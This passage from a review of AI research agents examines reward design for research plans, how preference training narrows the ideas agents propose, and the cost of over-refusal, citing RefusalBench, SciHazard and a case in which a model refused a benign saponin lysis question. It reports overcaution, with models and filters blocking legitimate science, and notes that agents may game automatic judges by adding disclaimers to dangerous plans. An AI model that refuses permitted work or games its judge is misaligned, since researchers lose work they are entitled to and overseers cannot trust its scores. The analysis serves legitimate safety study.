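The same model judged the agent in training and in the tests, so the agent may partly have learned what that judge accepts. A version with three billion parameters still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests after full training. The agents searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, up to three times per question, and wrote short answers.

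Scoring an agent's steps as well as its answer is a useful idea. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) uses separate scores for refusal, answer safety and query safety, so an agent that searches for harmful material and then declines to answer does not receive the full score. OpenAI's published safe-completion reward depends only on the prompt and the final response.

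*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) scored the reasoning and final answers of 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. In every model, the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answers, but by less than 0.03 on a five-point scale. The more serious problem is the rare case in which a model works out harmful details and then refuses. If a scaffold passes that reasoning to the next agent, the agent receives the details despite the refusal. *Chain of Risk* reduces the problem by adjusting activations while the model runs, not by training.

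Chen and colleagues called for alignment techniques tailored to deep research agents, and SafeSearch is the closest published attempt. No published study appears to have trained an ideation agent to propose safer research plans.

### A reward for a research plan

A developer who wanted to do this would first need a reward that falls as a plan becomes more dangerous. The danger depends on who follows the plan. For a plan $x$ and possible readers $u$, the expected harm is

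$$\text{harm}(x) = \sum_u P(u)\, P(\text{acts} \mid u, x)\, D(u, x)$$

where $D$ is the average damage if that reader acts on the plan. Suppose everybody who reads the battery plan follows it, and the chance of a fire is 0.1% for an experienced chemist and 5% for a beginner. If one reader in ten is a beginner, the overall chance is 0.59%. If only experienced chemists have access, it is 0.1%. The same text is nearly six times as dangerous in the first case, and a reward model that reads only the text would give it the same score in both.

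The damage also changes over time. Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK because nobody was using the scheme yet, but the same paper would have been dangerous a few years after adoption. A reward model trained on today's judgements will not reflect these changes unless the developer updates it or supplies the relevant facts with each plan.

Even a reward that ignored readers and timing would take too long to base on expert judgement. Experts in the SciHazard study needed an average of 1.47 hours per answer. At that rate, rating one answer to each of the 12,204 adversarial prompts in SafeSearch would take almost 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work, and reinforcement learning produces new answers throughout training. Training therefore needs an automatic judge, and the agent will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives lower harm scores to answers with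 disclaimers, for example, the agent will learn to add disclaimers to dangerous plans.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, show that developers can train an ideation model on a reward with no single correct answer, although their aim was quality, not safety. TIGER learns the taste of one researcher. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas for 400 real research requests. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and then used it to train an ideation model with eight billion parameters. For each idea, the reward is

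$$R = T - \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k$$

Here $T$ predicts how much the researcher will like the idea. The seven penalties $p_k$ are for misrepresenting earlier work, lack of novelty, poor feasibility, low significance, incoherence, wrong format and excessive length. Another model first rewrites each idea in neutral language, so that persuasive wording alone does not raise its taste score.

The three language models chose ideas from their own version of TIGER over GPT-4.1's in 57% to 68% of comparisons. The two researchers chose ideas from their own versions in 36 of 60 comparisons, which could be due to chance. With one of the language models as judge, the full system beat a version without the five quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons. Training on taste alone evidently produced ideas that scored well with the reward model but were worse in other ways.

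None of the penalties concerns harm. A developer could subtract a harm penalty too, but that might not be enough. Each quality penalty is at most 1, while training raised the average taste score by about 1.1 for two of the language models. With a harm penalty on the same scale, a dangerous idea that the researcher liked enough could still earn a higher reward than a safe one. Multiplying the rest of the reward by a safety score, as OpenAI does, would avoid this as long as the rest was positive. It would also be sensible for someone other than the researcher to judge the danger, because a researcher who likes bold experiments may also tolerate more risk.

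Gu and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to align idea generation with malicious objectives. The method would work the same way if the person rating the ideas preferred harmful ones, and its penalties for poor feasibility and incoherence would make those ideas more practical. Gu and colleagues also say that their quality checks do not guarantee benign use, and that people still need to assess potential harms before pursuing or sharing the ideas. They kept the ideation model small partly so that researchers could run it on their own hardware and keep unpublished ideas private. However, no provider could monitor a malicious user who ran the model this way.

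## Does preference training narrow the ideas an agent proposes?

Preference training makes highly rated answers more common, so an agent may propose fewer kinds of ideas. This matters less in chat, where the user needs only one answer and a typical one can be good. But a chemist who asks an ideation agent for ten ways to recover metals from old batteries gains little from ten versions of one solvent method.

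The worry about narrowed ideas combines three claims: that preference training reduces variety, that safety training in particular does so, and that the loss of variety harms research. There is good evidence that post-training as a whole reduces variety, almost none about safety training on its own, and only indirect evidence of harm to research.

### How ratings concentrate the output

One distribution of answers maximises the RLHF objective, which balances reward against drift from the reference model:

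$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. It is highest when the trained model $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$, because the divergence is then zero.

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a lower $\beta$ strengthens this effect and reduces variety. Suppose 60% of raters prefer idea A to idea B, and the reference model produces both equally often. A reward model that fits these ratings gives A a reward higher than B's by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would choose A over B 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would choose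 A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when groups of raters disagree, the majority's choice becomes far more probable than its share of support.

Raters may also share a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

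Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several ideas are equally useful, the exponential factor cancels and only the power $\gamma$ matters. The table applies this to three equally useful battery ideas with invented starting probabilities.

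| Idea | No bias ($\gamma = 1$) | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolve the binder in a solvent | 50% | 65.8% | 91.9% |
| Grind the binder off | 30% | 23.7% | 7.1% |
| Use bacteria to extract the metals | 20% | 10.5% | 0.9% |

If the agent generates ten ideas independently, the chance that bacteria appear at least once falls from 89% to 67% and then to 9%. This narrowing doesn't improve quality, because the ideas are equally good. It also doesn't make the set safer, because the idea that replaces the others is the one that led to a fire hazard.

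To check whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of chat answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model (a model before any post-training) assigned it a higher probability. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of this may not be bias, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The estimates also use the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they can't be put into the formula to predict how much variety a model will lose. And people who rate research ideas may value novelty more than people who rate chat answers do.

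### Variety before and after training

The best way to test the effect is to compare the same model before and after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

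| Version | Example answers | Preference comparisons | Rewards for checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 both lost about two-thirds of their variety, but mostly from imitating example answers, before preference training began. The Think version's examples came from only two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss. Preference training then had little variety left to remove. It reduced variety more in the Instruct version, whose examples came from more sources. The Instruct version also started from the Think model after its first stage, so its −38 includes some recovery. Preference training can reduce variety, but it caused only part of the loss in Olmo 3.

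Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. Research ideas have no answer key, and none of the 15 tasks involved generating them. The closest task may be creative writing, where the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model rated the trained models' stories higher than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

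Other models may behave differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can also be more varied than the human texts they should resemble, depending on the model and dataset.

### Research agents compared with human papers

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents' ideas with human work. Tang and Yang tested five set-ups: a single prompt, the ideation stage of AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory, and a version of Co-Scientist rebuilt from its published description. Each used GPT-5.4 or one of four open models. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers, and every set-up except the single prompt could search for more. The runs produced 219,655 valid ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power.

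To measure breadth, they converted the research question and method of each idea into an embedding $e_i$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between all pairs in an area:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - e_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

The other measures compare the ideas with later human papers that cite at least one of the five starting papers.

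| Measure | Agents | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score, estimated from similar papers for the agents | 0.387 | 0.492 |

Breadth was 7.5% lower for the agents, and the gap appeared in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Most of the ideas (90.4%) introduced a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question.

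Part of the gap may come from the design. An agent builds on five papers at once, so its idea tends to fall between them, and such midpoints will vary less than the papers themselves. A later human paper has to cite only one of the five, so it can differ more from the other four.

The study does not isolate post-training, because it never compares a base model with its trained version. Retrieval and ranking are unlikely to be the main causes of the narrowness, because the single prompt used neither and its ideas were no broader (0.546) than those of Co-Scientist (0.563) or ResearchAgent (0.570). The prompts are also an unlikely cause, since all asked for novelty, and Agent Laboratory, which demanded ideas "unlike anything seen before", had the lowest breadth (0.541). The remaining candidates are pretraining, the stages of post-training, and the task of building on five given papers.

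Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that the narrow ideas often share an aim of connecting separate lines of work. They gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and compared the models' ideas with those in the papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a need for such connections, compared with 12% of the human ones. The prompt asked for gaps across the papers, which invites this kind of idea, but other wordings gave similar results. The share rose when two of the models were allowed to reason at length, from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B. This study also included no base models.

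The scaffold can change the variety of ideas a great deal without any retraining. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3. Groups playing junior researchers produced the equivalent of 8.1 distinct proposals per topic, while groups playing experts from different fields produced 4.7. The experts' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Having agents write down ideas before seeing one another's also increased variety at the start of a discussion. The paper's claim that alignment compresses variety rests on comparing finished models that differ in much more than their alignment training.

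### Asking for more variety

A developer who rents a backbone model can't retrain it but can change the prompt. With Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the developer asks the model for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each is. The idea is that the most typical response to such a request is a varied list. The table shows variety scores out of 100, averaged over several models.

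| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement from verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, came from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performed about as well as or worse than asking for all the answers. For an ideation agent, this favors requesting many ideas in one call over repeating the same call.

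In one test, verbalized sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, so the trained model had evidently not lost all of it. This seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude that developers cannot fix the loss of variety at generation time alone. However, the only generation-time change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which did not restore variety.

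*Ground, Iterate, Trace* suggests that variety can also be recovered in research ideas, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Judges rated how distinct five ideas on the same topic were. With GPT-5.4, a single prompt scored 6.15 out of 10, and an agent that develops ideas over several rounds from a graph of the literature scored 8.28. With GLM-5.2, the scores were 7.94 and 8.80. An elaborate scaffold does not guarantee variety, however, since AI Scientist scored 6.88 with GLM-5.2, less than the single prompt.

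### Safety training on its own

No published study appears to have measured how safety training alone affects the variety of research ideas. Safety training could plausibly reduce variety, because refusals are much alike and a model that has learned to avoid hazardous subjects may also leave out harmless ideas near them, in addition to those it openly refuses to develop. But safety examples may be too small a part of post-training to have much effect on a request about a subject such as graph algorithms.

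The Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values, more than on most other tasks. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to imitating only two models, so it is not evidence that training models to be cautious reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues also found that verbalized sampling increased variety without making models less safe, so models can regain at least some variety without losing their refusals.

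Yuan and colleagues used a matched pair of OpenAI models to compare refusal training with safe completions. OpenAI could give both models the same harmless research goals and measure the breadth of their ideas, which would show whether the type of safety training affects this breadth. Testing whether safety training has any effect at all would require a third model without it.

### Can selection make up for a narrow set?

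A narrow set of ideas harms research only if it leaves out something that scientists would have used. Tang and Yang's citation scores suggest such a loss, but only weakly. The agents' overall score of 0.387 is lower than that of every individual set-up (0.411 to 0.427), which is hard to explain if the overall and individual scores cover the same ideas. Averaging the five set-ups would reduce the gap with human papers from 21% to about 15%. An idea's score is based on the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, a measure that correlates only weakly (0.155) with a human paper's own citations. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest ideas of the five models but the highest citation score, about equal to that of the human papers.

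*Ground, Iterate, Trace* cites more direct evidence: agents with more diverse ideas do better on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks. This finding is a correlation in one field, where an agent can easily test many ideas.

A defender of preference training could reply that if reviewing agents and scientists select only the best idea, it may not matter how similar the others are on average. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) gives this reply some support, because language models produced exceptionally strong product ideas even though they varied less as a set.

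How well selection works depends on how closely the ideas' qualities are related. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two ideas have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected quality of the best of $n$ ideas is

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The best of ten unrelated ideas is therefore 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of a hundred is only 1.25 above it, so generating ten times as many ideas does not make up for their similarity. A better average can: if training raises $\mu$ by 0.8 standard deviations, the best of ten similar ideas slightly beats the best of ten unrelated ones from the untrained model. Nobody appears to have measured these quantities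 for research ideas, and the formula assumes a perfect judge.

Automatic judges may share the preferences that narrowed the set of ideas. Gu and colleagues' reward models for TIGER based on Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each ranked pairs of ideas the same way as the other language model about 91% of the time. They agreed with the two PhD researchers only 46% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A tournament that uses such a judge could discard an unusual idea that a scientist would have chosen.

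Human selection avoids this problem but works on one list at a time. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) considers variety across the ideas that many researchers pursue. It cites an experiment in which AI help improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more alike. If a hundred battery laboratories use the same agent, each may pick a good idea from its list, but most may still end up testing solvents.

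## What do the safeguards cost legitimate research?

Over-refusal is easier to observe than the ideas an agent never proposes. In chat, a user who gets a mistaken refusal can reword the question. But a research agent feeds the result of each step into the next, so one refusal can leave the next step without input. For example, if the backbone model declines to propose a battery-recycling method because the papers in its prompt mention flammable solvents, the agent has no method to design an experiment for.

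Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that a protein-design agent may have to predict a structure, design a sequence and simulate the result, and that a refusal at any of these steps ends the run. They cite an earlier test in which three of six frontier models refused every task in an agent's protein-design workflow.

If a model wrongly refuses a share $q$ of calls at random, and any refusal ends the run, the chance of finishing a run of $n$ calls is

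$$(1-q)^n$$

If the model refused 3% of calls, 74% of ten-call runs would finish. ResearchAgent needs 57 calls for three rounds of review, and only 18% of runs that long would finish.

Real refusals are much less random than this. In RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on whether to refuse in only six of 703 matched trials, so refusal depended almost entirely on the prompt. If a project's subject alone decided the outcome, 97% of projects would never be refused, and the other 3% would fail however many calls they needed, even if the scientists tried again.

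A good scaffold can limit the damage from a refusal. ResearchAgent could still work if the model refused to write one of its 15 reviews, but not if it refused to write the method. But the scaffold has to detect the refusal first, or it will pass the refusal text to the next call as if it were an idea.

### Nineteen models, identical prompts

RefusalBench tests models with single prompts, not as agents, but the prompts resemble what a scaffold might send. It has 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task stays the same, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and only the target changes:

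- In the benign version, it is a human protein with no biosecurity flags.
- In the borderline version, it comes from an organism that requires the second-highest level of laboratory containment or is on the World Health Organization's list of priority pathogens.
- In the dual-use version, it is a toxin, or it comes from an organism that requires the highest containment or is on the US government's list of tightly regulated pathogens.

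In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and three judge models from other companies classified the responses. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. On average, the models refused 20.0% of benign prompts, 33.6% of borderline ones and 41.8% of dual-use ones. Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than half of the benign prompts.

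Refusals depended more on the developer than on the country. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's four models than for the others, after allowing for task and risk tier. The margin of error is wide (6 to 78 times) because there were so few models, but even the low end is a large difference.

Much of this probably comes from filters on Anthropic's service rather than the models' own refusal training. In a follow-up test with different system prompts, the great majority of Anthropic's refusals were responses blocked by the company's filter. Anyone who builds an agent on a rented model can change the model's instructions but not the provider's filter.

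The filter's effect also depended on the task, even when the target was a harmless human protein. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a structure, 25.0% of those to design a laboratory protocol and 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues suggest that the safeguards respond to how directly somebody could act on the answer. If so, they would especially affect ideation agents, which are meant to produce ideas people can act on.

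These rates and Anthropic's report that its newest classifier system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic can both be true, even if the classifiers are similar, though they may not be. A filter can rarely affect the average user and still make a model useless to a particular field. For example, if one exchange in 10,000 is about protein design and a filter blocks 77% of those, that adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate.

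### Youden's J

A refusal rate alone cannot show whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener and colleagues therefore also use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{risky}) - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{benign})$$

A model that refuses 60 of 100 risky requests and 10 of 100 benign ones has a $J$ of 0.5. If it refuses 95 and 90 instead, $J$ falls to 0.05, although the model refuses far more requests overall. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a negative score means the model refuses benign requests more often than risky ones.

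The table lists eight of the 19 models from highest to lowest overall refusal rate. The last two columns use explicitly harmful prompts instead of the dual-use ones.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Harmful refused | J with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% | 0.667 |
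| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 10.7% | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 1.3% | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate and almost the lowest $J$, because it refuses nearly everything. Grok 4.20 has only the seventh-highest refusal rate of the 19 models but the highest $J$.

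Claude Opus got worse by this measure between versions 4.6 and 4.7. The newer version refused 23 more prompts in most trials, 21 of them benign and two borderline. Version 4.6 already refused all the dual-use prompts, so version 4.7 could not improve on those, and $J$ fell by 65%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. Anthropic could reply that a stricter filter gives more protection against jailbreaks, which RefusalBench does not test.

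$J$ also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, though legitimate requests are far more common. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Based on the table, Grok 4.20 would refuse about 30 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 333. Refusing 333 legitimate requests may be acceptable if the harmful one could lead to a pandemic, but it would not be for a lesser danger. No single threshold suits both cases, and $J$ can't be used to decide where to set one.

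### A dangerous organism or a harmful task

The task is the same in every risk tier, and only the organism or toxin changes. A protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin would be useful for an antidote or a diagnostic test, but in the first version of $J$, refusing to help with an antidote counts as a success. One of the borderline targets comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, which many laboratories study to treat the disease.

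The explicitly harmful set avoids this problem. Its 15 prompts ask for a practical way to make something more dangerous and have no defensive or medical purpose. When these prompts are the risky class, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922, second only to Grok 4.20. It refused nearly all of the harmful prompts and few of the others, which is roughly what a working scientist would want.

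GPT-5.4 Mini shows the opposite change, from 0.379 to 0.064. It may react more to alarming names than to harmful purposes. The difference in scoring may also explain the change. Weidener and colleagues searched the first 600 characters of each answer to the harmful prompts for refusal phrases. In the main test, judge models scored the answers and also counted those that deflected the request. GPT-5.4 Mini deflected 14.9% of the dual-use prompts, and phrase matching could miss such answers.

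Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. They acknowledge that only independent experts could establish whether refusals of borderline and dual-use prompts were warranted. Until experts do so, the version with harmful prompts is the better guide to how much safeguards hinder legitimate research, although 15 prompts is a small sample.

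Neither version measures what a model leaves out when it does answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 16.2% of the dual-use prompts and partly answered 64.3%, with caveats or omissions. Nine of the 18 frontier models often gave partial answers. Nobody has rated the content of these answers, so any of them could be a safe completion that omits only the dangerous detail or a dangerous procedure with a disclaimer.

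RefusalBench has five authors, all employed by Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds AI research tools and would benefit if models refused less. They published their code and all but the harmful prompts, so others can check most of the results. Counting refusals of human-protein tasks as mistakes seems sound in any case.

### Over-refusal in deep research agents

Li and colleagues tested deep research agents on SciHazard's legitimate questions, which ask about defence, detection or emergency response. The agents' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 88.3%. Among the commercial agents, Sonar Pro refused 5.0% of the questions and Gemini Deep Research 15.0%.

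Subtracting these rates from the refusal rates on harmful questions gives Youden's $J$ for each system, which Li and colleagues do not report.

| Backbone | J in chat | J as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.654 | 0.450 (o3 Deep Research) |
| o3-mini | 0.385 | 0.417 (WebThinker), 0.342 (DeerFlow) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.010 | 0.121 (WebThinker), 0.258 (DeerFlow) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.481 | 0.459 (WebThinker), −0.358 (DeerFlow) |

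For o3-mini, $J$ hardly changed, because the agents refused fewer harmful questions and fewer legitimate ones. DeepSeek-R1's refusals became better targeted, and o3's became less so. Apart from the malfunctioning combination of Qwen3.5-35B and DeerFlow, running a model as an agent had a more consistent effect on how much it refused than on how well it distinguished harmful questions from legitimate ones.

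The agents' refusal rates on legitimate questions are all consistent with a sample of 60. With a sample that small, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would still be a serious problem in a process with many calls.

These results seem to conflict with the protein-design workflow in which three of six models refused every task, possibly because a scaffold can weaken a model's learned refusals but not a provider's filter. The agents in the table do not test this explanation, since none of them used a Claude model. If it is correct, an agent could become less safe because its learned refusals are weaker, and at the same time less useful because the filter still blocks legitimate requests.

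$J$ also varies with the question set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.677 on RefusalBench, but on SciHazard it refused 74.8% of the legitimate questions and 54.5% of the harmful ones, for a $J$ of −0.203. GPT-5.4 scored −0.072 on SciHazard, which suggests it recognises harm poorly, yet its answers were the least harmful of any chat model's. A measure based on refusals will underrate any model trained to give safe answers instead of refusing.

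### Refusals during real research

Benchmarks consist of artificial questions, but a small comparison from September 2026 shows over-refusal in practice. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im, Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick describe giving six models search tools and asking for a report on why saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells in clinical samples, and why it does so best in salty conditions. Laboratories use this method to remove human DNA so that they can detect microbes.

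Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did the four open models: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Quick scored the best reports from Kimi and DeepSeek at 85% and Opus 5's report at 75%. DeepSeek's report cost five cents and took three and a half minutes, while Opus 5.5's refusal cost two cents.

Quick wrote the only question and graded the answers, so the scores are weak evidence about which model is best. The refusal is more informative because the question has a plain diagnostic purpose and the same company's older safeguards allowed it. Anthropic explained in a notice that Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and that these could flag work close to biology research. Constantinides had also found the filters erratic. In one week, an earlier Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely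 discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

The post advises researchers in fields that Anthropic's classifier flags as risky to keep a backup model. Weidener and colleagues similarly suggest sending different parts of a task to different models. Either approach would keep an agent running, but an agent that tries several models in turn refuses only what all of them refuse. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at explicitly harmful prompts, so an agent with any of them as its backup would refuse almost none of these prompts. Over-refusal can therefore make research less safe if it leads people to use models with weaker protections.

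The only direct evidence from ideation agents concerns the judge. Across the main systems in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, providers refused to process nine of 1,953 generated ideas (0.5%). The refused ideas were biomedical, and only a quarter of the 40 topics came from the life sciences. If all nine fell in that quarter, the rate there was nearly 2%. An idea needed ratings from all three judges to receive a novelty score, so a refusal by one provider was enough to exclude it. In a tournament such as Co-Scientist's, a similar rule could remove a good idea before any scientist saw it.

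Safety research has the same difficulty, because researchers who measure harmful output need a model to read it. When a model refused to rate the severity of a SciHazard question, Li and colleagues sent the question to human experts. That works for a benchmark with a few thousand questions. It would not work for a monitor that has to read every step of every run, and such a monitor is of little use if it refuses to read dangerous text.

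### Access for verified researchers

Better text classifiers will still make some mistakes, because the text does not show who is asking. A provider can instead verify its users and relax its safeguards for people with a legitimate need. OpenAI already adjusts its safeguards in the other direction, applying stricter refusals to users it has flagged as high-risk.

The possible gain is large. Suppose a safeguard refuses a share $t$ of harmful requests and $f$ of legitimate ones. The provider exempts verified users, who send a share $v$ of the legitimate requests and $w$ of the harmful ones. Then

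$$J = (1-w)\,t - (1-v)\,f$$

For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harmful prompts, $t$ is 1 and $f$ is 0.766, so $J$ is 0.234 without exemptions. If verified users sent 80% of legitimate requests and 2% of harmful ones, $J$ would rise to 0.827, but if they sent only 30% of the legitimate requests, it would rise to 0.444. The values of $v$ and $w$ are invented, but in this example the benefit depends mostly on how many researchers can get verified.

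Universities and large companies can vouch for their staff more easily than hobbyists and small laboratories can vouch for themselves. The hobbyists and small laboratories would be left with a model that refuses to discuss hazards, even though they have the most to gain from advice on safety equipment such as fume hoods.

A user's credentials have to be verified outside the prompt. Weidener and colleagues tested five models on 36 prompts with four alternative system prompts, one of which stated that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. Anthropic's two models still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. This is sensible because someone with harmful intent could make the same claim, but it means that describing a project honestly doesn't help a legitimate researcher.

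Agents make it harder to verify who is making a request, because a company that sells an ideation agent may send the requests of hundreds of scientists through one account with the model's provider. The provider could verify the company and trust it to check its customers, but every customer would then have the same level of trust as the company. The provider could instead require the agent to pass on each scientist's identity, but that would give it a record of what each scientist is working on.

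An exemption should also lift only the safeguards against misuse. A verified chemist still needs a warning about the fire risk in the battery plan. If a provider switched off all checks for trusted users, the people most likely to carry out the experiments would lose protection against accidents.

### Models and tools without gates

A provider can restrict access only to models it runs itself. Anybody can download an open model, and *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why safeguards on such models rarely last. Users can often undo safety training cheaply by training the model further, and can often remove the classifiers that come with it.

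A developer can make a model harder to misuse by leaving hazardous material out of its initial training data. AISI tested this filtering on open protein models, which are smaller than chat models and learn mainly from biological data. The models lost the targeted abilities and largely kept the others, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training.

If open models can do the same work, verification burdens honest researchers and stops few others. The saponin comparison supports this objection for one literature question, on which open models did at least as well as Opus 5. The objection is weaker for tasks on which the restricted models are clearly better, because verification keeps that additional ability from unverified users, at least until open models catch up.

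Some developers of specialised biological tools, such as models that design molecules, protect them by publishing only part of the method, architecture or data. A coding agent could weaken this protection by filling in what the developer left out. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, which AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built to test whether leading coding agents can re-create published tools from limited information. AISI expects agents to get better at this as their research and coding skills improve, and warns that success could undermine safeguards that rely on keeping a tool closed.

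Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, are also concerned that coding agents could help people modify existing biological tools or build harmful ones. They describe an earlier division of the risks, in which chat models help novices by making knowledge accessible and biological tools extend what experts can do. An agent that can build such a tool for a novice would blur this division.

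A request to reproduce a published machine-learning model looks like ordinary programming, so a filter for dangerous biology may not flag it. Anthropic's safeguards showed a similar gap in RefusalBench, where its models refused every borderline protein-design prompt but only 35.0% of prompts asking for code to analyse data on the same kinds of organisms. Weidener and colleagues point out that this could be an oversight or a deliberate judgement that code is further removed from harm. That judgement is harder to defend if coding agents can rebuild restricted tools, but extending the filter to code would subject many more researchers to over-refusal.

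### What scientists want to keep under their own control

Providers decide most of these questions, but scientists also have views on where the limits should be. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, is based on interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. They did not agree on a single boundary for acceptable use across tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026).

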